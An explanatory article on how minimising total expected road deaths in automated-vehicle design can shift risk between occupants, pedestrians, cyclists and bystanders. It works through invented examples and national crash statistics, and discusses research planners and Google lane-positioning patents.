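# How minimising total expected road deaths can shift risk between occupants, other road users and bystanders

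## The objective, the people at risk and the figures

In an automated vehicle, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, with or without a person ready to take over. Its makers and the authorities that allow it on public roads need to compare the safety of different ways of driving. The simplest method is to add up the deaths expected from each and choose the one with the lowest total. But almost any change in how a vehicle drives also changes who it puts at risk.

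In an invented example, a car carrying three people is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry passes on the car's other side. Any space the car adds on the cyclist's side comes off its gap to the lorry. If the software steers towards the lorry, a wobble by the cyclist is less likely to end under the car's wheels, but the lorry is more likely to sideswipe the car and hurt the people in it. The lorry driver, sitting high up in a far heavier vehicle, is in little danger either way. The car could also drop back and wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. That helps the cyclist and the people in the car, but anyone driving behind them has to brake without warning. An instruction to "drive safely" does not settle which of these the car should do.

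### A sum over groups

One goal that does settle it is the expected-fatality objective: add up everyone's probability of dying, and prefer the option with the lowest sum. For a whole population it is easier to do the adding group by group. Let N be the number of people in a group. Let E be each person's exposure, meaning the amount of travel or contact with traffic over which that person runs the risk, often in miles. Let p be the probability of death per unit of exposure. Then the expected number of deaths is

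D = Σ (N × E × p)

with one term for each group. "Expected" has its statistical sense here, an average over many repetitions, so that a D of 1.6 deaths a year means about sixteen deaths in ten years. Every death counts as one, whoever dies, and injuries do not enter.

Here is the sum for an imaginary town, with round numbers.

| Group | People | Miles each per year | Deaths per billion miles | Expected deaths per year |
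|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrians | 100,000 | 200 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Cyclists | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 1.6 |

Suppose the town can have one of two software updates for its cars. Update A cuts the occupants' risk per mile by a fifth, which prevents 0.2 deaths a year. Update B eliminates cyclist deaths, which prevents 0.1. Minimising total deaths means choosing A, which leaves 1.4 deaths a year against 1.5 under B. A cyclist in this town runs ten times an occupant's risk per mile and twice an occupant's risk per year, but there are so few cyclists that B prevents fewer deaths. Neither update makes any group worse off, so A is an unequal gain rather than a risk shift, in which one group's risk rises as another's falls. The objective does not distinguish between the two. An update that prevented 0.3 occupant deaths and added 0.05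 cyclist deaths would be chosen over both A and B, because it would leave a total of 1.35.

### Manoeuvre, design and fleet

The same objective can apply to the choice of a single manoeuvre, the design of a vehicle or its software, or the decision to allow a fleet on the road.

For a manoeuvre, the sum covers the handful of people nearby over the next few seconds, using probabilities the software estimates from its sensors. Those estimates may well be better for some people than for others. In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) criticise a remark by Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager of driver assistance systems, to the effect that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. They object that a car has good data about its passengers and poor data about everyone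 else, so favouring those it is surest of saving means favouring passengers, who are also the manufacturer's customers. The expected-fatality objective differs from von Hugo's rule because it still counts an uncertain danger to a pedestrian, weighted by its probability. The objection partly applies to it, though, because if the estimates are poor for people outside the car, the worst errors in the sum will concern them.

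Engineers fix a setting when they design a vehicle, and the vehicle then applies it in every encounter. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Borenstein and colleagues quote the US crash investigators' preliminary findings that the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on a human operator to step in, but had given the system no means of alerting the operator. Uber had therefore made the decisive choice before the car set out. Sudden braking is mostly a hazard to the people in a car and behind it, so a setting that suppresses it protects them at some added risk to anyone in front.

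When an authority decides about a fleet, it compares expected deaths with and without the fleet. In this comparison, N and E can change as well as p, because a new service may affect how much people travel and how they do it.

### Occupants, others and the baseline

Companies say that safety comes first. John Krafcik, for example, called it the "number-one priority" when he was chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Borenstein and colleagues cite his remark and ask whose safety he had in mind. Answering that question requires terms for the groups of people involved.

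An occupant is a person riding in the vehicle whose design or behaviour is in question. Anyone else taking part in traffic is an "other road user", whether in another vehicle, on a motorcycle or bicycle, or on foot. Other road users without a vehicle body to protect them (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) are vulnerable road users. A bystander is someone outside the traffic encounter who is still affected by it, such as a person on the pavement or a patient waiting for an ambulance that a stalled car has blocked. These labels depend on the vehicle under discussion. The lorry driver in the opening example is an other road user when the car's software is at issue and an occupant when the lorry's is. Official statistics use "occupant" more loosely, for anyone inside any vehicle.

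Whether a group has gained or lost depends on its baseline, which is the risk it would face without the change, usually with human drivers on the same roads. That baseline is hard to establish. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new automated car with modern safety equipment, driving on empty city streets in fine weather. Its maker compares it with the average human driver, who drives a twelve-year-old car, sometimes in snow, at twilight or drunk. The automated car would look good in that comparison however poor its software was. Road type alone makes a large difference. They report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous class of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest.

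They also describe what they call a risk subsidy. Automatic emergency braking might make a car much safer, while the computer driver makes the same car somewhat more dangerous than a human driver would. The car may still beat the national average, which includes many old cars without such braking, so the comparison hides the harm from the computer driver. As evidence that this can happen, they cite Noah Goodall's analysis of an automation feature that a human driver has to supervise. Early adopters had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Comparing a car with the average fleet shows whether it is better than what is on the road now, while comparing it with the same car under human control shows whether the computer is the better driver. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a maker can pass one without passing the other.

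### Risk borne and risk imposed

A vehicle's danger to its occupants can differ greatly from its danger to everyone else, as it does for large trucks, those rated at over 10,000 pounds. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, reports that 5,340 people died that year in crashes involving a large truck. Of these, 920 were in the truck, 3,753 were in other vehicles, and 667 were pedestrians, cyclists or others outside a vehicle. Nearly five other people died for every truck occupant. The disproportion was greater still in crashes with more than one vehicle, in which 360 truck occupants died. These counts do not indicate fault, because they include car drivers who swerved into a truck as well as those whom a truck ran into. They do show that a truck could become safer for its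 driver with no benefit to most of the people who die in truck crashes.

The British Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) gives both deaths among each type of road user and deaths among the other parties to their collisions. The expected-fatality objective counts both equally. In a 2017 passage that Borenstein and colleagues quote, however, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that human driving should become illegal once automated vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, a test that covers only imposed risk.

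### Who dies on the roads now

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, the latest full year. That is 6.7% fewer than in 2024, and a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The count covers anyone, inside or outside a vehicle, who dies within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a public road. It therefore includes a pedestrian killed by a car on the pavement, but not a patient who dies because an ambulance came late.

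The table's US breakdown by group comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), with vehicle occupants found by subtraction. The British figures are the Department for Transport's, as road.cc and Highways Magazine reported them.

| Group | United States, 2025 | Great Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 22,785 (62%) | 629 (41%), cars only |
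| Motorcyclists | 5,758 (16%) | 386 (25%) |
| Pedestrians | 6,529 (18%) | 364 (24%) |
| Cyclists | 1,148 (3%) | 79 (5%) |
| Others | 420 (1%) | 80 (5%) |
| Total | 36,640 | 1,538 |

The American figures are estimates and will change slightly. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), which uses state data, reports 6,732 pedestrian deaths for the same year, about 200 more than NHTSA. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a newer national total of 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, but does not break it down by group.

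These proportions matter when the objective is to minimise total deaths. In the United States, cutting vehicle occupants' deaths by about 5% would save as many people as ending all cyclist deaths. In Britain, the equivalent cut in car occupants' deaths would be about 13%. The same objective, applied to the same cars, would therefore give designers more reason to protect occupants in the United States than in Britain. The American proportions have also changed over time. According to NHTSA, people outside an enclosed vehicle made up 20% of the dead in 1996 and 38% in 2024. Deaths in one group can also rise while the total falls. This happened in the United States in 2025, when cyclist deaths rose by 4%, though that is only 45 people and may reflect more cycling.

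Death counts leave out exposure, which can reverse which groups appear most at risk. Motorcyclists account for a quarter of British road deaths but 1% of the traffic, according to *UK Road Casualties Remain Low But Serious Injuries Rise*, an article on Mondaq. The road-safety charity Brake puts British deaths per billion miles travelled at 128 for motorcyclists, 24 for pedestrians and 22 for cyclists. National headline rates are no substitute for these figures, because they include pedestrian deaths but not the miles pedestrians walk. Great Britain had 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*, compared with 11.9 in the United States.

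An authority can also use the American figures to estimate how long it must wait for evidence. At the 2025 average, vehicles drive about 91 million miles for each death of any kind, about 510 million for each pedestrian death and about 2.9 billion for each cyclist death. A fleet that keeps to city streets will meet more pedestrians and cyclists than that average implies, so the wait there should be shorter. Even so, the authority will learn something about total deaths from a fleet's record long before it learns anything reliable about cyclist deaths.

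### Positive risk balance

The best-known approval test based on a total is positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less total harm than human driving. It comes from a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission, which Koopman and Widen quote as saying that licensing is not justifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". A companion rule accepts any risk that technology cannot remove, as long as the balance stays positive, and the German car industry has since adopted the test as its guide. The test sets a threshold, whereas the expected-fatality objective is to minimise deaths, so a fleet that reduced harm by 1% would pass even if another design could have halved it. Harm also includes more than deaths. The size of the required improvement is disputed. Koopman and Widen cite one report that considers a 10% improvement enough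 to justify deployment, and another study that found a vehicle four or five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. All these margins apply to the total. The commission separately asked for low risk to vulnerable road users, but a fleet can achieve a positive balance without it, so Koopman and Widen treat the test as necessary but not sufficient.

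## How the total can fall while one group's risk rises

Total deaths can fall through an equal gain, an unequal gain or a risk shift. In an equal gain, everyone's risk falls by the same proportion. In an unequal gain, some people's risk falls by a larger proportion than others'. Only a risk shift leaves some people in more danger than before.

In a hypothetical city where humans drive all the vehicles, 100 people die on the roads each year. The transport authority can replace most of the city's cars with one of two automated designs. The occupants in the table are the people in those cars. Everyone will travel as much as before and by the same means, so each group's deaths will change in proportion to its risk.

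| Group | Baseline deaths per year | Design A | Change | Design B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 60 | 30 | −50% | 48 | −20% |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 30 | +20% | 20 | −20% |
| Cyclists | 5 | 6 | +20% | 4 | −20% |
| People in other vehicles | 10 | 9 | −10% | 8 | −20% |
| Total | 100 | 75 | −25% | 80 | −20% |

Anyone minimising total deaths would choose Design A. Compared with human drivers, it prevents 31 deaths a year inside vehicles but adds six outside them (five pedestrians and one cyclist), for a net saving of 25. A therefore shifts risk from occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Under B, 18 more occupants die than under A, while 13 fewer people die in the other groups. To avoid making pedestrians and cyclists worse off, the authority would have to accept five more deaths a year than under A.

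Design B cuts every group's risk by the same proportion, a fifth. It saves twelve occupants but only one cyclist, because far more occupants were dying to begin with.

Suppose engineers kept A's protection for occupants while bringing pedestrian deaths down to 24 and cyclist deaths down to 4. Every group would then be safer than with human drivers, but the gain would be unequal, with deaths falling by half among occupants and by just 4% among pedestrians. The total would be 67, so anyone minimising deaths would choose this version over both A and B. Minimising total deaths shifts risk in this city only because the authority has no better option than A.

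### Shares, counts and rates

People often describe road deaths by each group's share of the total, which also depends on how many people die in the other groups. A rising share can therefore look like evidence of a risk shift even when the group's own risk has not risen. In the invented city, pedestrians are 25% of the dead at baseline, 40% under Design A and 36% under the improved version of A. The last two shares are close, but pedestrians are in more danger than at baseline under A and in less under the improved version. If all the occupants survived and nothing else changed, the pedestrian share would rise from 25% to more than 60%, although walking would be exactly as dangerous as before.

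If pedestrian deaths rise while total deaths fall, pedestrians' share of deaths must rise. A steady or falling share therefore rules out a shift of risk onto pedestrians, provided that total deaths fell and people walk as much as before. The share of American road deaths that occur outside enclosed vehicles has risen since 1996, but that alone doesn't show whether the risk to people outside those vehicles rose. Answering that also requires the number of deaths and some measure of how much people walked and rode.

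A group's risk per mile can rise even when fewer of its members die, if they travel less. Suppose the new cars frightened people into walking a third fewer miles, and pedestrian deaths fell from 25 to 20. At the old risk per mile, about 17 pedestrians would have died, so each mile on foot would have become 20% more dangerous.

The unit of exposure also affects how risks compare. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, calculated death rates for American buses and cars, mostly from 2008 to 2017 data. Per mile each person travelled, bus passengers died at about a nineteenth of the rate of people in cars. But per mile driven, buses were involved in twice as many deaths of people outside the vehicle as cars were (1.6 per 100 million vehicle miles, against 0.8). Per hour driven, buses were involved in fewer such deaths than cars (17.8 per 100 million hours,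 against 20.9), because buses move much more slowly.

Whether a switch from cars to buses would put pedestrians in more danger depends on how many cars each bus replaces. On these rates, a bus that replaces one car increases the danger to people outside it, while a bus that replaces three reduces it. This comparison is rough because buses spend more of their time than cars do on crowded city streets, which may explain some of the difference between their rates per mile.

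### What happens at the lowest total

Designers can also adjust a setting by degrees. Suppose cars have a setting from 0 to 10 that makes them brake hard less readily as it increases. At 0, they brake hard for anything that might be a person, which endangers their occupants and whoever is behind. At 10, they almost never brake hard. In this invented case, each step up prevents four occupant deaths a year. Annual pedestrian deaths equal 20 plus 0.4 times the square of the setting, so they rise slowly at first and then faster.

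| Setting | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 44 | 26.4 | 70.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 6 | 36 | 34.4 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The first step up from 0 prevents four occupant deaths and adds 0.4 pedestrian deaths. Each later step also prevents four occupant deaths but adds more pedestrian deaths than the step before. At 5, a very small further step would add as many pedestrian deaths as it prevented occupant deaths, so the total stops falling there.

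The same reasoning applies to any number of groups. Let x be the setting and D₁, D₂ and so on the expected deaths in each group. At the lowest total,

dD₁/dx + dD₂/dx + … + dDₙ/dx = 0

Each term is the rate at which one group's deaths change as the setting changes. If the terms add up to zero and one of them is negative, at least one other must be positive, so any further small step that helps one group hurts another. If every term is zero, a small step makes no difference to anybody.

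This holds only at an interior minimum, one inside the range of possible settings rather than at its edge. If a lower speed were safer for everyone, the total would be lowest at the car's lowest possible speed. Slowing further would still help every group, but the car could not go any slower.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner, the software that picks a car's path and speed. In ordinary driving, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress, and takes the path with the lowest sum. A car that weighs speed against safety like this may never reach the lowest total risk. It may be driving at a speed where slowing down would make everyone safer, and then the conflict is between safety and journey time, with no need to choose among road users.

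The condition also doesn't determine whether any group ends up above its baseline, because that depends on where the change started. Suppose the city ends up with automated cars at setting 5, with 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians dying each year. If the cars were at setting 0 before, pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30, which shifts risk onto pedestrians. If they were at setting 10, pedestrian deaths halve but occupant deaths rise from 20 to 40, which shifts risk onto occupants. If the cars had human drivers who reacted slowly, and 55 occupants and 40 pedestrians died each year, the change makes both groups safer.

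The available options can also change. Streetsblog's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025), an article on an advocacy news site, objects to framing the problem as a car's choice between hitting a cyclist and hitting an oncoming vehicle, because a cycle lane with a physical barrier removes that choice. A measure like that lowers one group's risk at every setting, so designers could find a new lowest total at which everyone is safer than before. If any conflict between groups remained, small adjustments from that new minimum would again lower one group's risk by raising another's, but fewer people would be dying than before. The trade-off remains for a car company that cannot rebuild the street as a city can.

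### Which way the risk moves

Although occupants are the largest group, an objective that counts every death equally often favours pedestrians in a single encounter, because a collision is much more likely to kill them.

The harm estimates in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues help explain why. They start from each party's sudden change of speed, which is larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the planner's equation gives a change of about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car. The pedestrian also has no seat belt, airbag or bodywork, so an impact can be fatal at a speed that would hardly injure anyone in the car.

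Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a death, and hitting another car has a 1 in 200 chance. Software that minimises expected deaths would then avoid the pedestrian unless the other manoeuvre were more than twenty times as likely to end in a collision. As a result, people in cars would have more collisions, though most would be survivable.

Minimising total expected deaths can lead a car to protect the cyclist in front of it, but lead the car's maker to spend its safety budget on the people inside. This is because the size of each group matters again in design decisions, as it did for the two software updates in the imaginary town.

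Simulations provide some evidence on encounters. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the simple sum, using 683 scenarios with junctions, merges and motorway driving. Its planner could minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's, or both together, with progress as a further goal. At one junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when the planner minimised only the car's own risk, but stopped to let the vehicle pass when the planner counted both risks.

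Across all the scenarios, a planner that counted both its own car's risk and other road users' risk, instead of only its own car's, cut the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7%. Compared with the self-interested planner, it shifted risk onto the occupants. Counting only other people's risk produced the highest total risk because it put so much danger on the car. Leaving any group out of the sum, including the occupants, can therefore raise the total. Tolksdorf and colleagues measured the expected severity of collisions, though, so their percentages can't be read as changes in the number of deaths. The other vehicles in the simulation also followed fixed paths and did not respond to the car.

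In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared a "selfish" planner, which minimised the car's own risk, with a "standard" planner that ignored risk and their own "ethical" planner. They looked at pedestrians and cyclists separately, and examined the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the selfish and ethical planners, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was significantly lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced a higher risk than other people, because they suffer more harm in a collision.

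They also report that taking risk into account made every group safer than the standard planner did. If that holds for the selfish planner as well, pedestrians are safer with it than with the standard planner, but less safe than with the ethical planner. Calling a planner selfish is therefore only clear if the baseline is stated.

These results support counting pedestrians' risk, but they do not isolate the effect of minimising the total, because the ethical planner also penalised differences between people's risks and the worst possible injury. The simulations also produced few crashes, and in those the selfish and ethical planners did similar harm to people outside the car.

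Geisslinger and colleagues included the penalty for differences in risk because the total can be low even when a few people face very high risks. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner with the same kind of penalty. Such a penalty detects risk shifts poorly because it depends on the gaps between people's risks, whether or not anyone is worse off than before. It can count against a change that makes everyone safer but benefits some people more than others.

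All of this assumes that the estimates are right, including those for people outside the car. Suppose that, in the earlier braking example, the software estimated pedestrian deaths at half their true number. It would predict 55 deaths in total at setting 5 (40 plus 15) and 50 at setting 10 (20 plus 30), so it would choose 10. But 60 pedestrians would die instead of 30, and the true total would be 80 instead of 70. If the estimates were double the true number, the software would choose 2.5, and the true total would be 72.5. With these invented numbers, underestimating the danger to pedestrians causes ten extra deaths a year, while overestimating it causes two or three.

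Moving the cars from setting 0 to setting 5 leaves pedestrians worse off but reduces total deaths by ten. If a bad estimate moves the cars from 5 to 10, pedestrians are again worse off, and total deaths rise by ten. Someone who accepts risk shifts to lower the total has no reason to accept the second move.

### Thought experiments at national scale

The best-known example of a risk shift is hypothetical. Goodall wrote in 2021 that an automated vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable", although 900 fewer people would die overall. Koopman and Widen later quoted the sentence. Goodall used the example to argue that a single benchmark is not enough and that making one kind of road user safer should not put another at greater risk.

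His case saves ten people for each extra death, whereas Design A in the invented city saves about five. An authority looking at a single year's national figures could miss the shift. An extra 100 deaths would have raised the American pedestrian toll in 2025 by about 1.5%, and chance alone can easily move a count of that size by 80 or so from one year to the next.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives a harsher thought experiment that makes the shift obvious. Affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths would still fall. Koopman starts from the 7,522 pedestrians who died in the United States in 2022, and three times that number is a little over half of the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. Because he makes the riders rich and the pedestrians poor, he also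 rules out the reply that everyone gains in the end because the same people ride one day and walk the next.

His comparison leaves out motorcyclists and cyclists, whose deaths would presumably continue, but including them does not change the conclusion. If every death inside a vehicle were removed from the American estimates for 2025, pedestrian deaths tripled and all other deaths stayed the same, the total would fall from 36,640 to about 26,900. Pedestrian deaths could rise to nearly four and a half times their present level before the total returned to 36,640.

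In the same experiment for Great Britain, the total would have risen. Preventing every car occupant's death in 2025 would have saved 629 people, but tripling pedestrian deaths would have added 728 deaths. Minimising total deaths would therefore mean rejecting the change in Britain but accepting it in the United States, even though the effect on a pedestrian's risk would be the same in both countries.

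In Koopman's second hypothetical, annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by an automated car that was speeding and had run a red light. He says he does not expect this to happen. Pedestrian deaths would rise even as the total fell, because fewer than 10,000 pedestrians of all ages die each year now.

A rise in one group's risk would be harder to see in an example from Koopman and Widen, in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90% but automated vehicles rolling through stop signs cause all the remaining ones. Pedestrians as a group are far safer, but those who cross at stop signs may be in more danger than before if human drivers had killed fewer of them there.

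Whether a change is a risk shift therefore depends partly on how finely one divides people into groups. Koopman and Widen are concerned with any distinguishable group whose harm rises above its baseline. Their examples include road workers, children, people with restricted mobility and people with darker skin. Finer divisions will reveal more shifts, but there has to be a limit, because if every person were a separate group, almost any change to traffic would count as a risk shift. Even under Design B, the 20 pedestrians who die need not be among the 25 who would have died with human drivers.

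## How driving software moves risk with speed, spacing and lane position

Driving software constantly chooses a speed, a distance from other road users and a position in the lane, and each choice slightly changes the danger to people nearby. Because the same software may drive thousands of cars, a change too small to notice in one encounter can add up to several deaths a year across a fleet. Companies rarely publish how their software makes these choices, so the most detailed accounts come from university researchers and patents.

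### One planning cycle

At every time step, the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues first predicts where other road users will go. A neural network predicts a most likely path for each one, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner then generates many candidate paths for the car, which vary in speed and sideways position.

For each candidate path, the planner estimates the risk to each road user, including the car itself:

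R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision involving that road user, and H is the harm the collision would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both vary along the path, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H.

H is the estimated probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury. It depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle between them and the point of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it to American crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. Because H covers serious injuries as well as deaths, their planner's total is closer to expected serious injuries than to expected deaths.

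The planner then compares each path with a maximum acceptable risk. For example, overtaking a group of cyclists might exceed the limit, while staying behind them would not. If some paths are within the limit, the planner chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, discomfort and slow progress. If none are, it chooses on risk alone. The car follows the chosen path for one time step, then the planner repeats the process. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the limit to public debate.

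The simplest part of the risk cost is the average over the n road users the car has detected:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The formula gives every road user's risk the same weight, but it can still count people unequally because it treats a bus with forty passengers as one road user, the same as a lone cyclist. The expected-fatality objective would count all forty passengers.

Dividing by n keeps the cost on the same scale in quiet and busy streets, but the penalty for slow progress is not divided. A pedestrian's risk of 0.01 adds 0.005 to the cost when there are two road users and 0.0005 when there are twenty. The ranking of paths by risk alone stays the same, but in the busier street that pedestrian's risk counts only a tenth as much in favour of slowing down.

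The planner can also give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road illegally, but the weight never falls to zero. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because of the danger their mass creates, which favours pedestrians and cyclists. Minimising expected deaths would allow neither discount. Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of their simulations, in which other road users did not react to the car.

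Even the penalty for slow progress affects how risk is distributed, although pedestrians aren't part of its calculation. By the planner's equation, if a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h instead of 50, the pedestrian's sudden change of speed drops from about 48 km/h to 29, and the car's drops from 2.4 km/h to 1.4. Nearly all the safety benefit of slowing down goes to the pedestrian, while the occupants lose time. A designer who raises the penalty for slow progress therefore exposes pedestrians to more danger.

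### A car between a lorry and a cyclist

Suppose a car with one occupant is catching up with a cyclist while a lorry approaches on the car's other side. The software can choose from four paths. The table gives invented figures for expected deaths per billion such encounters. The lorry driver's risk is close to zero on every path.

| Path | Car occupant | Cyclist | Driver behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
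| Overtake close to the lorry | 120 | 20 | 0 | 140 |
| Overtake in the middle | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Overtake close to the cyclist | 30 | 100 | 0 | 130 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

If human drivers normally overtake close to the lorry, software that moves to the middle halves the occupant's risk and doubles the cyclist's. The total falls from 140 to 100, so the shift saves lives overall. Moving closer still to the cyclist would lower the occupant's risk by another 30 but raise the cyclist's by 60.

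A designer could also multiply the cyclist's risk by a weight before adding it to the occupant's. Any weight between 0.5 and 3 selects the middle of the three overtaking paths. A weight below 0.5 selects the path close to the cyclist, and a weight above 3 selects the one close to the lorry. Software that counted only the occupant's risk would use a weight of zero.

With three people in the car, the occupants' expected deaths triple on every path. The totals for the overtaking paths become 380, 220 and 190, so the path close to the cyclist now has the lowest. The cyclist's risk would be two and a half times as high beside the full car as beside a car with one occupant. A planner that counted each road user once would keep to the middle in both cases.

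Waiting has the lowest total of expected deaths, but whether the software waits depends on the value assigned to time. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites US Department of Transportation values from 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those rates, a ten-second delay for the occupant and the driver behind is equivalent to about eight expected deaths per billion encounters. Including the delay, the total for waiting would be equivalent to 58 expected deaths per billion encounters, against 100 for overtaking in the middle. The software would overtake only if time were assigned more than six times this value.

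### Goodall and the Google patents

In a 2014 conference paper, *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall considered whether an automated car should accept a small risk to its passengers to spare other people an equal or greater risk.

In a 2016 article, Goodall argues that debate about automated cars had concentrated too much on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about choosing who dies when someone must. Ordinary driving involves less dramatic choices about lane position, how much room to leave a pedestrian and how far to stay behind the vehicle ahead. A driver who swerves slightly to avoid a jaywalker takes a small risk for a stranger, perhaps by instinct. With an automated car, programmers may have made that choice years earlier. Goodall argues that once the choice is in software, any imbalance in risk will show up as an imbalance in actual crashes.

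Goodall's main example comes from a Google patent on lane position. An automated car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it moves away from the truck, towards the small car. Goodall presumes it does this to maximise overall safety, since hitting the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, he expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to the transfer of risk. He thinks this seems unfair, though the public might accept it if the maker explained and justified it. The people in the automated car would probably benefit more than the truck driver, because they would be more badly hurt in a collision with the truck.

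An earlier Google patent with the same title, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), describes the mechanism in more detail. The system estimates when the car will be alongside each nearby object, then looks up how much space to leave based on features such as the object's type, size and speed. Large trucks, fast cars, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians get more room. Each distance has a weight that determines how strongly it affects the car's path, and it can be either a strict minimum or one that the car may violate.

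In their patent, Dolgov and Urmson suggest rules of thumb that imitate human drivers. They don't calculate expected deaths, but when the road is too narrow to keep every preferred distance, the weights and strict minimums determine who loses space. The patent shows how a designer could build a risk shift into a car, but it isn't evidence that Google deployed one.

Goodall also discusses a second Google patent, which does add up risks. A car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic lights, and the software must decide whether to change lanes to see better. It multiplies each bad outcome's severity score by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian scores 100,000, a collision with an oncoming vehicle 20,000 and being struck by a large truck 5,000. Disrupting a planned right turn scores 50, the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall warns that the scores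 are only examples and may not match any real system, but they show how much danger a modest score for inconvenience can justify.

Following distance raises a similar problem. Software might leave a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a collision, and these tend to be heavy. Goodall points out that the car could then collide disproportionately often with smaller, cheaper cars. If people on low incomes own most of those cars, the policy could look discriminatory even though its designers only meant to improve safety.

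Regulators have largely left companies to decide how driving software distributes risk. In a 2017 talk, *Risk Management*, Goodall noted that US federal regulators used their 2016 guidelines to ask developers to consider ethics, but dropped the request the following year. He concluded that industry would set any specific ethical standards.

### Counting the car's risk, other people's, or both

Tolksdorf and colleagues call the three versions of their planner "egoistic" (counting only the car's own risk), "altruistic" (only other people's) and "collective" (the average of the two). The collective version weights risk equally whichever vehicle bears it, so its risk term is a simple total. However, it adds up risk by vehicle rather than by the number of people inside.

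The researchers ran each of the 683 scenarios seven times, for a total of 4,781 runs. They ran the egoistic version once and the other two versions three times each, assuming in turn that other road users had low, moderate and high uncertainty about where the car was going.

The collective version raised the car's risk by about 8% and cut other road users' risk by 8% to 22%, but these percentages start from different levels, so they can't be used alone to work out how far the total fell. Tolksdorf and colleagues report that the collective version's total was always equal to or lower than the egoistic one's, and that the difference was largest when others' uncertainty was low. So in some settings the collective version may mainly have moved risk from other vehicles to the car.

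The altruistic version had the highest total risk. It put the car in more danger, but did not consistently bring other people's risk far below the level the collective version achieved. At T-junctions, the altruistic car's average distance from the nearest vehicle was 3.6 to 4.0 metres, depending on the assumed uncertainty, which was closer than the egoistic car's 4.1 metres.

Cars that considered others lost little time at those junctions. The collective car covered about 1% less ground than the egoistic car, and the altruistic car covered between 2% and 11% less. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed other drivers had a good idea of its intentions, but slowed down and took a wider gap further back when it assumed they were less certain.

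Those assumptions about uncertainty also make the percentages hard to interpret. A sum of expected deaths needs one probability for each collision and a separate estimate of harm for each party. Tolksdorf and colleagues use two probabilities for each collision, because another driver may be less sure of the automated car's path than the car is of theirs. On a real road, a surprised driver may brake late or swerve, but the other vehicles in the simulations never reacted, so surprise could not cause a crash. The researchers also set the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of how other road users predict an automated car are still at an early stage. Part of the reduction in other people's risk therefore reflects an assumption about what they could foresee.

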